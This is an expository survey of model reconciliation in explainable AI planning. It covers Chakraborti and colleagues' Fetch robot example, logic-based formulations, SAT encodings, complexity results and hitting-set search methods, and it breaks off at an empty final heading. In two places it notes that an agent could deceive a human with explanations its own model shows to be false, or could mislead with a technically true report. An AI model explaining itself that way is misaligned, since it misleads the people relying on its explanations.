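# Bidirectional and logic-based model reconciliation between humans and agents

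## The original problem: explaining a plan to someone with a different model

Model reconciliation is a way for an artificial agent (a robot or a software planner) to explain a plan that a person finds wrong or puzzling. It assumes that the person objects or is puzzled because the two have different models, or descriptions, of the task. The agent explains its plan by pointing out where the person's model differs from its own. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) named the idea and first formalized it. Earlier planners had justified their plans in terms of their own model alone, which Chakraborti and colleagues called a soliloquy. Such an explanation may help an engineer who is debugging the system and knows its workings, but it does little for anyone else.

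The definition has lasted, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) restates it almost unchanged. But it only covers the agent correcting the person. Much of the later work comes from asking what should happen when the person is right.

### Planning tasks, valid plans and optimal plans

The 2017 formulation uses classical planning, where the outcome of every action is certain. A model of a task includes a finite set of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The model also specifies an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Facts outside the goal may end up true or false.

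The model also lists the available actions. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and a cost. It has two kinds of effect: facts it makes true, add(*a*), and facts it makes false, del(*a*). Carrying out *a* in state *s* produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old state with some facts struck out and others written in. Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

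A plan π is a sequence of actions. It is valid in a model M if the preconditions of each action hold when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan is not valid in M. A plan is optimal in M if it is valid and no valid plan has a lower cost. C\*(M) denotes the cost of an optimal plan.

Both properties depend on the model. The same four actions can be optimal in one model, wasteful in another and impossible in a third. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the problem with an example that contains all three cases.

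### The robot that has to tuck its arm

Fetch is a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that goes up and down. It must tuck the arm and lower the torso before driving because it may otherwise topple over, but a newcomer would not guess this. In the example, the robot must carry a block from one location to another. Both parties agree on the initial state and the goal but have different models of the actions.

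| Action | Agent's model | Human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the starting location, with arm tucked and torso lowered | Requires only that the robot be at the starting location |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The agent plans to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. If every action counts equally, the agent's model allows no better plan than these four steps. The human's model allows a three-step plan without the tuck, so the agent seems to the human to be wasting effort.

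Adding one fact to the human's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain the agent's plan. The three-step plan is then no longer valid in the human's model, and the agent's plan is optimal. The human still does not know that the torso must be down or that tucking the arm lowers it, but does not need to know either for this plan in this case.

The general definition follows the same pattern. Call the agent's model M_A and the human's M_H, and let π\* be a plan that is optimal in M_A but not in M_H. Break each model into elementary statements, such as "move has the precondition arm-tucked" or "the initial state includes block-at-location-1". An explanation is a set of additions to M_H and deletions from it. Every added statement must occur in M_A, and every deleted statement must be absent from M_A. The changed model M_H′ must then satisfy

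C(π\*, M_H′) = C\*(M_H′),

so that the agent's plan is optimal for the human too. Strictly, the 2017 definition asked only that the plan come closer to optimal than before, and reserved the equation for explanations it called complete. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, moved the equation into the definition itself, and that is the version most later work starts from.

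The explanation has to show that the plan is optimal. Showing only that it works would be simpler, but the human in the Fetch case never doubted that. Tucking the arm is harmless in the human's model, so the four-step plan is already valid there. The human wants to know why the agent doesn't choose a plan that seems better, and an explanation answers this only if it rules out every such alternative.

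The requirement that every change agree with M_A serves a separate purpose. Chakraborti and colleagues observed that without it, an agent could deceive the human with explanations that its own model shows to be false. The requirement keeps the agent honest in that sense, but its explanations can still be false because M_A can contain false statements about the world.

An agent can also resolve the disagreement by giving up its plan and doing what the human expects, which planning researchers call explicable behaviour. The expected plan is usually worse according to the agent's own model, and sometimes the agent cannot carry it out. Fetch, for example, cannot drive with its arm out.

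### What makes an explanation a good one

Chakraborti and colleagues asked for four properties in an explanation, including completeness, conciseness and computability. Completeness, described above, means that the human's model contains no better plan after the explanation. Conciseness means making few changes to that model, on the view that a longer explanation is harder to absorb. Computability is how easily the agent can work out the explanation.

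An explanation is monotonic if the agent's plan stays optimal in the human's model whatever further differences between the two models come to light. Without this property, later true information can undo a good explanation. Suppose the human has accepted that moving requires a tucked arm, and later learns that it also requires a lowered torso. In the human's model, tucking still leaves the torso up, so the agent's plan now fails there, and the human expects the robot to tuck and then crouch as well.

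For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation has two parts: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. This explanation holds whether or not the human later learns about the arm. Until they do, crouching looks as good as tucking, so the agent's plan is tied for optimal, which is enough. The shortest complete explanation is a single change that is not one of these two, so an agent cannot always start with the shortest complete explanation and extend it into a monotonic one.

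These properties conflict. An explanation that lists every difference between the models is complete, monotonic and trivial to compute, but it can be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is nearly as easy, but it can miss the error that makes another plan look better. How much shorter an explanation can be depends on the task. In their experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues made artificial "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from standard planning problems. In a block-stacking domain with ten differences, a complete explanation needed two or three changes and a monotonic one needed three to five. In a logistics domain with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so they were at most one change shorter than the full list. Finding the shortest explanation also requires searching through possible models, which takes steeply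 more time as the number of differences grows.

### Two things "the human's model" can mean

M_H can stand for what the human takes the task to be, or for what the human takes the agent's model of the task to be. In the 2017 definition, it is the human's approximation of the agent's planning problem. The 2021 article explicitly defines it as the model the human believes the robot is using. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) treats it both as an approximation of the robot's model and as the planning problem that the human considers.

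In the Fetch example, the agent's model is right about what the robot needs in order to move, so a human who is wrong about this fact is also wrong about the agent's model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati use a second example, in which a robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on the original floor plan. The robot takes a route that the floor plan shows as blocked, and explains that the way is now clear. Here too, the commander is wrong about both the building and the robot's model of it. In other cases, a person can be wrong about one but not the other.

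In a variant of the story, a corridor has just collapsed, and the commander has heard about it from someone at the scene. The robot's map still shows the corridor open. The commander wrongly assumes that the map is up to date and cannot understand why the robot is heading there. If the robot reports that its map shows the corridor open, the report meets every condition in the definition of an explanation, because it is true of M_A and makes the plan optimal in the model that the commander attributes to the robot. The commander can now understand the plan, but the corridor is still blocked, and a commander who took the explanation as news about the building would be worse off for believing that the corridor was open.

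Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, distinguish a related pair of models. One is the human's own model, which an agent needs to anticipate what the human will do. The other is the human's model of the agent, which the agent needs to explain itself. The agent cannot access either model directly, so it works with an estimate of each. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, add that the parties are meant to be able to carry out the models they act on, whereas a model that one party attributes to the other is only an expectation and may describe things the other cannot do.

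### Four assumptions

The 2017 formulation is tidy because it holds a good deal fixed. Four of its assumptions matter most for what came later.

The original method assumes that the agent's model is correct. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, state this assumption explicitly, reasoning that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have updated it. But an agent can be wrong without knowing it, and they grant that explaining may reveal such an error. The 2021 article is more careful. It allows that the robot's model may not be the ground truth, though the robot can explain only with what that model contains. Either way, the method has no step that changes M_A. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, show why such a step is needed.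 Their wheelchair-mounted robot may fail to open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open. Telling the user this explains the failure but doesn't get the drawer open. They therefore let the user reply that the drawer is closed, and the reply overwrites the robot's model. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, presume neither party's model is correct, although their proposed experiment covers only incomplete models, not ones that contain falsehoods.

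The agent also has to know the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the agent would have to learn this model, but they assumed it was given, in PDDL, so they could focus on generating explanations. Five years later, Ho and Tran found that most approaches still made this assumption, and pointed out that a human may change her mind without the agent noticing. An agent with a wrong estimate of M_H will correct mistakes the human hasn't made and miss ones she has made.

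An explanation in this sense is an unordered set of changes, which the agent delivers in a single message. Zhang and Zakershahrak argue that order matters, using a conversation between two friends as an example. One proposes a trip to an outlet store. The other replies that her car is ready, that the rain will stop soon and, last of all, that today is a holiday and the shops are closed. The same three facts would have been less annoying with the holiday first. Ho and Tran replace the single message with rounds of exchange, in which the human can answer a proposed explanation with an objection or a lower-cost plan. The 2017 paper mentioned further dialogue as a possibility, including dialogue that changes the robot's model, but did not formalise it.

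Finally, every explanation concerns a plan's optimality. This requires a human who can tell whether a plan is optimal, and Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the human plans as well as the planner does. (The 2021 article suggests a looser test, in which the plan need only come within some margin of the best.) The focus on optimality also excludes many ordinary disagreements, such as whether a plan works at all or why a robot cannot pick up the cup in front of it. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a broader condition, under which an explanation is needed when the goal follows, after some sequence of actions, from one party's theory but not from the other's. This condition depends only on what follows logically from each theory, not on whether a plan is optimal.

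### Formulas, consistency and entailment

A formula is a statement built from simple statements with words such as "not", "and" and "if … then". Let *t* stand for "the arm is tucked" and *m* for "the robot can move". Then ¬t means the arm is not tucked, and m → t means that if the robot can move, its arm is tucked. A knowledge base is a finite set of formulas. Suppose the agent's knowledge base is KB_A = {¬t, m → t} and the human's is KB_H = {¬t}.

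The statements *t* and *m* can each be true or false, which gives four possible situations. A knowledge base entails a formula φ, written KB ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every situation in which all of KB is true. All of KB_A is true only in the situation where the arm is out and the robot cannot move, so KB_A ⊨ ¬m. The human's KB_H is true in two situations, and in one of them the robot can move, so KB_H does not entail ¬m. Adding m → t to KB_H makes it entail ¬m, so that formula is the explanation.

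A set of formulas is consistent if at least one situation makes all of them true. Suppose that the human also believes *m*, so that KB_H = {¬t, m}. This set is consistent but contradicts the agent's conclusion. If the human now adds m → t, no situation makes all three formulas true. By the definition above, the enlarged set then entails everything, including both ¬m, as the agent intended, and *m*. Dropping any one of the three formulas restores consistency, and the definitions don't determine which one to drop. The 2017 approach would drop *m*, because the other two formulas are in KB_A. But a human who has just watched the robot roll across the room with its arm out has reason to keep *m* and reject the rule.

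## Stating the disagreement in logic

The logical version of model reconciliation replaces the two planning models with two knowledge bases. In place of the disputed plan it has a formula φ, which can be any claim that follows for the agent but not for the human. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, defined it as follows. Suppose that KB_A ⊨ φ and that KB_H does not entail φ. An explanation is a set ε of formulas from KB_A such that

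(KB_H ∪ ε) \ γ ⊨ φ,

where γ contains the formulas that the human must give up to keep her knowledge base consistent. If ε contradicts nothing she believes, γ is empty. KB_H here stands for what the human takes the task to be, as far as the agent can estimate it. The two parties must also use the same symbols for the same things.

The formulas in γ all come from KB_H, and none may belong to ε. So when an explanation conflicts with the human's beliefs, the human's beliefs are always the ones given up. A preliminary version from 2019 avoided such conflicts by assuming that KB_H is a subset of KB_A, so the human can be missing formulas but cannot hold any that the agent lacks.

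Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give a small example with a conflict in it:

KB_A = {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c}, KB_H = {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}, φ = b.

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬a ∨ b is another way of writing a → b. Here *a* means that a corridor is clear, and *b* means that the robot can get through. The agent believes that the corridor is clear and that a clear corridor lets the robot through, so *b* follows. The human accepts the same rule but thinks the corridor is blocked, so *b* is true in some of the situations that fit KB_H and false in others.

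Adding *a* to KB_H gives {a, ¬a, ¬a ∨ b}, which no situation satisfies. Removing ¬a leaves {a, ¬a ∨ b}, and now *b* follows. The explanation is therefore to add *a* and remove ¬a. The agent doesn't need to mention ¬a ∨ b, which the human already accepts, or ¬a ∨ c, which has no bearing on *b*. The agent would give the same explanation even if its map were out of date. The 2024 paper states the assumption that a human formula inconsistent with KB_A counts as false from the agent's point of view.

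Published definitions differ on how much belongs in ε. In the 2020 paper, ε must entail φ by itself, so ε would be {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which includes the rule the human already knows. The 2024 definition requires only the new part, {a}. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, let the supporting formulas come from both knowledge bases and minimise only the number that are new to the human. The human may then reach the agent's conclusion partly through a premise that the agent doesn't hold. They add that one may want to rule this out in planning applications by requiring the whole support to come from KB_A.

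Every version needs some limit on size, because the whole of KB_A always qualifies as an explanation. So does φ itself, if it is in KB_A. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) compares such trivial answers to a parent's "because I said so". It ranks explanations by the number of formulas in ε, the number that the human lacks, or the total length of the formulas.

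### Writing a plan as formulas

Actions change what is true, so a planning task must be translated before it can serve as a knowledge base. The standard method, which Kautz and Selman introduced in 1992, fixes the number of steps *n* in advance. Each fact gets a copy for every moment from 0 to *n*, and each action gets a copy for every step.

The 2022 article illustrates this with a generator. Switching it on requires a full tank, sets it running and uses up the fuel. Switching it off requires it to be running and achieves the goal, which is that the generator has run. The plan is to switch it on and then off, so *n* is 2. Below, fuel₀ means that the tank is full at the start, and on₀ means that the agent switches the generator on in the first step. The symbol ∧ means "and", and *i* stands for 0 and 1 in turn.

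| Part of the task | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Initial state | fuel₀, ¬running₀, ¬ran₀ |
| Goal | ran₂ |
| Preconditions | onᵢ → fuelᵢ; offᵢ → runningᵢ |
| Effects | onᵢ → runningᵢ₊₁; onᵢ → ¬fuelᵢ₊₁; offᵢ → ranᵢ₊₁ |
| Frame axioms | ¬runningᵢ ∧ runningᵢ₊₁ → onᵢ; fuelᵢ ∧ ¬fuelᵢ₊₁ → onᵢ; ¬ranᵢ ∧ ranᵢ₊₁ → offᵢ |
| One action per step | ¬onᵢ ∨ ¬offᵢ |

The frame axioms prevent facts from changing for no reason. Without the last one, the other formulas would allow the generator to have run by the end even though nobody touched it. Each axiom lists the actions that could have caused a change. If no action can cause a change, the axiom rules it out, so the full encoding also includes formulas such as "an empty tank stays empty".

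A solver then looks for a situation that satisfies all the formulas. Since ran₀ is false and ran₂ is true, the agent must have switched the generator off in one of the two steps. It can't have been the first, because the generator wasn't running yet, so it was the second. Switching it off then requires running₁, which in turn requires on₀. The true action copies, on₀ and off₁, are the plan. In general, the formulas for *n* steps are consistent exactly when a plan of at most *n* steps exists, since the agent may leave a step empty.

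### Why validity and optimality need different tests

The formulas specify the rules of the task but not which actions to take. Each situation that satisfies them represents one course of action that reaches the goal, so a task with several plans has several such situations. Ordinary entailment requires a formula to be true in all of them, so a plan would count as valid only if it were the only plan.

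Vasileiou and colleagues therefore use two kinds of entailment. A knowledge base skeptically entails φ if φ is true in every situation that satisfies the knowledge base, which is what ⊨ has meant so far. It credulously entails φ if φ is true in at least one such situation. Both definitions require the knowledge base to be consistent, so an inconsistent one entails nothing rather than everything.

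Write *g*ₜ for "the goal holds at moment *t*". A plan π of *n* steps is valid for the human if KB_H credulously entails π ∧ gₙ, which means that on at least one possible course of events the agent carries out the plan and reaches the goal. It is optimal if, in addition, KB_H skeptically entails

¬g₀ ∧ ¬g₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬gₙ₋₁.

The test has to cover every situation because a shorter plan would appear as a situation in which the goal holds early and the agent then does nothing. "Optimal" here means having the fewest steps, whereas the 2017 definition let actions have different costs.

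The tests for validity and optimality also call for different kinds of change to KB_H. Adding a formula can only rule out situations. If no situation that fits KB_H contains the plan, additions alone cannot make the plan valid, and the human must also retract a formula. Additions can help make a plan optimal by eliminating shorter plans, as the precondition that the arm must be tucked did in the Fetch example.

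The formula the human gives up is often a frame axiom. Suppose she doesn't know that the generator can be switched off. As far as she knows, no action makes "has run" true, so her frame axiom rules out that change. To accept the plan, she must replace this axiom as well as learn about the new action. The 2022 article instead leaves the axiom out of KB_H and adds the missing formulas without removing any. But then nothing in KB_H prevents "has run" from becoming true on its own, and the plan already passes the test for validity before any explanation. KB_H also initially allows the goal to come about after one step. The added formulas rule this out, so the explanation still establishes that the plan is optimal.

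### Explanations that use only one knowledge base

The 2024 paper calls an explanation monolithic if it comes from the agent's knowledge alone. Such an explanation is a subset of KB_A that entails φ and would no longer do so if any formula were removed. It is the logical counterpart of what Chakraborti and colleagues called a soliloquy. In the corridor example, the explanation is {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which repeats a rule the human already accepts and does not address her belief that the corridor is blocked.

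Abduction, which Levesque formalized in 1989, also works with a single knowledge base. It looks for a statement that, if true, would make a puzzling claim follow. A formula α explains a query *q* if KB ∪ {α} is consistent and entails *q*. Usually α must come from a list of simple statements permitted as hypotheses. If KB contains only ¬a ∨ b, then *a* explains *b*, whether or not anyone believes *a*. In reconciliation, *a* qualifies only because the agent holds it. If KB also contains ¬a, as the human's does, abduction can't propose *a*, because adding it would make KB inconsistent and abduction never removes formulas.

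Vasileiou and colleagues compare the approaches on two planning problems, which the 2022 article retells with generators. In the simpler one, the only action is to switch the generator on, and the goal is that it runs. The human doesn't know that switching it on starts it:

KB_A = {fuel₀, ¬running₀, running₁, on₀ → fuel₀, on₀ → running₁, ¬running₀ ∧ running₁ → on₀}

KB_H = {fuel₀, ¬running₀, running₁, on₀ → fuel₀}

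The explanation consists of the two formulas that KB_H lacks. Once the human adds them, on₀ follows. The frame axiom alone would be enough to derive on₀, but without the other formula she would not learn what the action does. Since KB_H again lacks a frame axiom, it already allows a situation in which the agent switches the generator on and the generator runs, so the explanation changes the plan from possible to necessary.

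According to Vasileiou and colleagues, abduction doesn't apply here because KB_H contains no causal rule connecting a hypothesis to the query. That is true if hypotheses have to be simple facts. But their statement of Levesque's definition doesn't restrict hypotheses to facts, and if α can be any formula, the missing rule qualifies as a hypothesis. Many false rules would also qualify. Abduction has no second knowledge base for choosing among the candidate rules, whereas reconciliation takes the rule from the agent's knowledge base.

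In the other problem the generator has an alternative starting procedure that needs a half-full tank. The tank is full, so the agent plans to use the ordinary switch. The human thinks that only the alternative procedure works, and her frame axiom is

¬running₀ ∧ running₁ → alt₀.

Her knowledge base, KB_H, contains the goal, running₁, so it implies that someone used the alternative procedure. That procedure requires a half-full tank, which she knows the generator doesn't have. KB_H is therefore inconsistent before the agent explains anything. Abduction fails because adding formulas cannot make an inconsistent set consistent. Reconciliation replaces the axiom with ¬running₀ ∧ running₁ → on₀ ∨ alt₀ and adds on₀ → running₁. The result is consistent and implies on₀.

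This human's beliefs are consistent, and she merely thinks that the goal is out of reach. But the encoding lists the goal among her beliefs, so anyone who thinks that a task can't be done in *n* steps appears to contradict herself. Abduction can't handle this case, which a method for explaining plans has to cover.

### Questions that are not about plans

The definition of an explanation does not involve plans, so φ can be any claim that formulas can express. Vasileiou and colleagues tested their 2021 method on planning tasks and on problems from satisfiability solver competitions. They note that it works for any system of constraints in which a program can check whether a given subset is satisfiable.

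Course scheduling is a more everyday case. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *TRACE-cs*, built a system that answers questions such as "Why not this course instead of that one?" about an eight-semester computer science degree. Each variable stands for taking a certain course in a certain semester. The rule that Data Structures requires Introduction to Computer Science becomes one formula per semester. For the third semester it is

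¬DataStructures₃ ∨ Intro₁ ∨ Intro₂,

so a student who takes Data Structures then must have taken the introduction in one of the first two semesters. A language model translates the student's question into formulas, which she checks. A solver finds a minimal set of constraints that rules out her alternative, and the language model turns their English labels into an answer.

Vasileiou and Yeoh judged all of the system's explanations correct on 550 questions. GPT-4.1, which had the same schedule and constraints but no solver, got 54.1% right. Its answers averaged 159 words against the system's 82, but took 4.3 seconds instead of 14.7. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.1, and Vasileiou and Yeoh expected that models with better reasoning might narrow the gap. The system's perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the solver works from the same constraints that define a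 correct answer, which leaves errors in translation as the remaining risk.

*TRACE-cs* has only one knowledge base, so its explanations are monolithic. If a student knows the prerequisite rule but wrongly believes that her schedule already includes the introductory course, the system might still cite the rule to her. To address her mistake instead, it would need a KB_H.

### Planning with continuous quantities

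Hybrid planning covers tasks in which some quantities change continuously, such as the fuel in a moving truck. Actions can take time, and some processes and events are outside the agent's direct control. The 2022 article encodes these tasks in much the same way as before, but the formulas can contain arithmetic. It replaces steps with "happenings", the points in time at which something changes.

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid task whether a plan exists, although some restricted classes are decidable. No general planner for such tasks can guarantee an optimal plan either, and the plan with the fewest happenings isn't always the best. In the article's example, a car has to cover a certain distance and stop. In the plan with the fewest happenings, the car accelerates once and brakes once, but it gets there sooner if it keeps accelerating until halfway. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore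 explain only why a hybrid plan is valid. In tests on eight hybrid domains, most explanations took under a second to compute.

The researchers also tested such explanations on people. Participants planned a delivery by truck after being told that the truck burned one gallon per mile, when the true figure was two. The direct route therefore looked feasible, but the truck would have run out of fuel. Of the 35 participants who saw an explanation, 32 then produced a working plan, compared with 9 of the 37 who were told which actions were wrong but not why. This is good evidence that people can use such a correction. However, the researchers had supplied the false belief and told participants that their model contained errors, so the study didn't test whether people would accept a correction to something they had their own reasons to believe.

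When a hybrid planner finds no plan, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the planner has failed. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses this by proving within fixed bounds that no plan exists and using reconciliation to explain why. The method examines paths to the goal and uses linear programming to find an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped. The agent gives the human these constraints as the reason the task has no solution.

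### What the encoding costs

A knowledge base for *n* steps contains nothing about what happens after step *n*, so inconsistent formulas show only that no plan of *n* steps or fewer exists. The limit matters less when explaining a given plan, because an ordinary planner can find the plan first and its length then sets *n*. This is enough to compare the plan with every shorter one. But a human who is thinking of a longer plan made up of lower-cost actions can't state her objection in this form.

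The encoding also grows quickly, because it repeats the rules of the task at every step. The generator, with three facts, two actions and two steps, already needs 13 variables and 28 formulas. The formulas that forbid simultaneous actions cover every pair of actions, so their number grows with the square of the number of actions. In the 2022 article's tests on block stacking, the logical method took about 1 second to find a two-part explanation for a 6-step plan and 70 seconds for a 26-step plan. The search method of Chakraborti and colleagues took at most a second for either, but it was far slower on long explanations. For a 6-step plan that needed a ten-part explanation, it took 500 seconds, while the logical method took one.

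Finally, most people can't read the formulas. The frame axioms are especially unnatural, since few people who learn that a switch starts a generator would also note that if the generator starts, someone must have used the switch. The encoding turns the one fact about the switch into two formulas and copies each for every step. Vasileiou and colleagues group the copies when they search for an explanation, but the number of formulas is still a poor measure of how much a person has to learn. They never intended to show people the raw formulas. In the truck study they wrote the explanation by hand and showed it beside an animated map, while *TRACE-cs* relies on English labels and a language model. The logical guarantee covers only the formulas, so someone still has to check that the English matches them.

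## Finding the smallest explanation

An agent can always explain its plan by listing every difference between its model and the human's, which takes almost no work. It is much harder to find the smallest set of those differences that still makes the plan optimal in the human's model.

Ten differences between the agent's model and the human's give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible explanations. To test one, the agent makes those corrections to the human's model and checks that its plan works there, which is easy. Then it has to check that no better plan exists. If the plan has ten steps and the task has 20 actions, about 512 billion nine-step sequences could be better. A planner can rule out most of them without trying each one, but no known method is fast on every task.

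### How hard the problem is

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) turned the search into a yes-or-no question: given the two models, the plan and a number *k*, is there an explanation with exactly *k* changes? They proved that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The class Σ₂ᵖ is easiest to understand by comparison with NP. If the answer to a question in NP is yes, a computer can quickly check some piece of evidence for it. "Is there a plan of at most ten steps?" is in NP because the evidence is a plan, which the computer can check by running it. For an explanation, the evidence is a set of *k* changes, and checking it means confirming that every cheaper plan fails. Each cheaper plan is quick to test, but there may be too many to test them all quickly. Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions of this form: is there an *x* such that, for every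 *y*, some quickly checkable condition holds? A question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other in it.

Sreedharan and colleagues proved that the question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ by writing it as a single formula, which states that there is a choice of *k* changes under which the agent's plan works and every shorter sequence of actions misses the goal. They proved that the question is as hard as any in the class by turning an arbitrary statement of the form "for some X, φ holds for every Y" into a planning task. The explanation sets the values of X by changing the human's initial state. A rival plan sets the values of Y with its first few actions, and it can then reach the goal only if φ is false. The agent's plan is a longer string of filler actions that always works, so it is optimal in the corrected model exactly when the chosen X makes φ true for every Y.

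Finding a plan no longer than the agent's is NP-complete. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, finding a smallest explanation for the agent's plan is harder than that in the worst case. Finding a plan of any length is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe to be harder still, but the length-limited problem is a fairer comparison because the agent already has its plan.

### Searching through possible models

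The original method of Chakraborti and colleagues searches a space of models, starting with the human's and correcting one statement at a time to match the agent's. It tries all single corrections before any pair, and all pairs before any triple. For each model, it uses a planner to check whether the agent's plan is optimal. The corrections that produce the first model to pass this check are a smallest explanation.

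In the Fetch example, the two models differ in three statements, so the search space contains eight models. The human's own model fails the test. Three models are one step away from it, and only the one in which moving requires a tucked arm passes, so the search stops there.

The search first tries corrections that involve an action in the agent's plan or in the best plan of the model it has reached, because other corrections can't change how those two plans compare. This ordering cut the search time from 168 seconds to 73 on one block-stacking problem, but it made little difference in the logistics and rover domains. The number of differences between the two models had a much larger effect. On another block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

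Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the test for optimality with three quick checks. The agent's plan must work in the corrected model. Its cost must be lower there than in the human's original model, or the plan the human expected must no longer work. Every action in the agent's plan must also produce something that a later action or the goal requires. On two logistics problems, this took 36 seconds instead of almost 100. But it returned three corrections, while the smallest complete explanation has five, so the human could still have found a better plan.

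The search for a shortest monotonic explanation, one that later corrections can't undo, starts instead from the agent's model and restores the human's errors for as long as the plan stays optimal. If restoring a set of errors makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. On four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, it examined only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

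### Using contradictions to guide the search

In the logical version, KB_H ∪ ε entails φ exactly when KB_H ∪ ε ∪ {¬φ} is contradictory. An agent can therefore look for an explanation by looking for a contradiction, and fast solvers exist for that. The 2021 method by Vasileiou and colleagues uses this approach, adapting an algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2015 for finding the smallest contradictory part of a single knowledge base.

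The method relies on two kinds of set. A minimal unsatisfiable set (MUS) is a contradictory set of formulas that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set of formulas whose removal makes a contradictory knowledge base consistent, with no formula removed needlessly. Restoring consistency requires removing at least one formula from every MUS. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection. The MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, and the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes, so either collection determines the other. Reiter proved this in 1987 in work on diagnosing faults.

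Take the following case:

KB_A = {a, a → b, b → c, d, d → c}, KB_H = {b → c, d → c}, φ = c.

The agent can derive *c* in two ways, from *a* by way of *b*, or directly from *d*. The human accepts both rules that lead to *c* but has no reason to believe *b* or *d*. Adding ¬c to KB_A makes it contradictory. The method holds ¬c and the human's two rules fixed, so it can remove only *a*, a → b and *d*. To restore consistency, it must remove *d* and break the chain from *a* to *b*, so the MCSes are {a → b, d} and {a, d}. Their minimal hitting sets, {d} and {a, a → b}, are the two minimal sets of formulas that would convince the human.

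The method usually doesn't need to compute every MCS. It keeps a list of those found so far, finds a smallest set containing at least one element from each, and tests whether *c* follows once the human adds that set.

| Round | MCSes found so far | Proposal | Does *c* follow for the human? | New MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | No | {a → b, d} |
| 2 | {a → b, d} | {a → b} | No | {a, d} |
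| 3 | {a → b, d}, {a, d} | {d} | Yes | |

When a proposal fails, the solver enlarges it with the agent's other formulas, one at a time, as long as *c* can still be false. In the first round it can add *a*, but then adding either a → b or *d* would force *c* to be true, so those two formulas form the new MCS. In the second round, {a → b} and {d} are equally small. The table assumes that the solver picks {a → b}, although picking {d} would have let it finish a round sooner.

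The result is a smallest explanation because every explanation has to hit every MCS. If a set contained neither a → b nor *d*, the human could accept all of its formulas while *c* was still false. So a smallest set that hits the MCSes found so far can't be larger than the smallest explanation, and once such a set passes the test, no smaller set could. The loop must also end, because no MCS can appear twice. Each proposal hits all the MCSes found so far, and each failure produces one that the proposal missed.

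If the human's beliefs contradict the agent's, the method removes an MCS from the human's formulas before the loop starts. Sreedharan and colleagues object that this doesn't cover every false belief that needs correcting. Suppose the human thinks that pressing a button opens a door, while in the agent's model nothing opens it. If the agent's plan never uses the button, the two knowledge bases can be consistent, so the method leaves the false rule in place. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that a shortcut through the door would remain in the human's model. The agent can still make its conclusion follow by adding its frame axiom that a closed door stays closed. But this axiom and the human's rule together imply that nobody ever presses the button, so she would reach the right conclusion for a bad reason.

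They also object that, for planning tasks, the method makes the plan valid for the human before it explains why the plan is optimal. Suppose that in her model one action lacks something it needs. The agent can tell her that the action doesn't need it, or that an earlier action provides it. Either correction makes the plan valid, but the second might also make a better plan possible in her model, and the agent would need further corrections to rule that plan out. A method that settles validity first can choose the second correction and produce a longer explanation than necessary.

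Vasileiou and colleagues compared their method with model-space search on 12 planning problems, four each from block stacking, logistics and a rover domain. They made the human's model by deleting parts of the agent's and stopped each run after 1,500 seconds. These are five of their eight scenarios:

| Missing from the human's model | Size of explanation | Model-space search | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
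| One precondition per action | 1–4 | 0.4–18 s | 0.05–4 s |
| One precondition and one effect per action | 2–6 | 1–141 s | 0.1–125 s |
| All preconditions | 5–8 | 130–356 s | 0.2–145 s |
| Several preconditions and effects per action | 5–8 | No problem solved | 0.2–137 s |
| All actions | 6–12 | Not available | 0.5–118 s, one problem unsolved |

The hitting-set method was much faster than the search when the human was missing a lot of information, but it wasn't always faster. On one block-stacking problem in the second row, it took 125 seconds and the search took 9.5. Vasileiou and colleagues also ran it on 12 puzzles from satisfiability competitions, deleting between 10% and 40% of the human's formulas and cutting parts out of others. It found an explanation in 46 of the 48 cases. The largest explanation contained 708 formulas and took 92 seconds to find.

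### Translating the problem for existing planners

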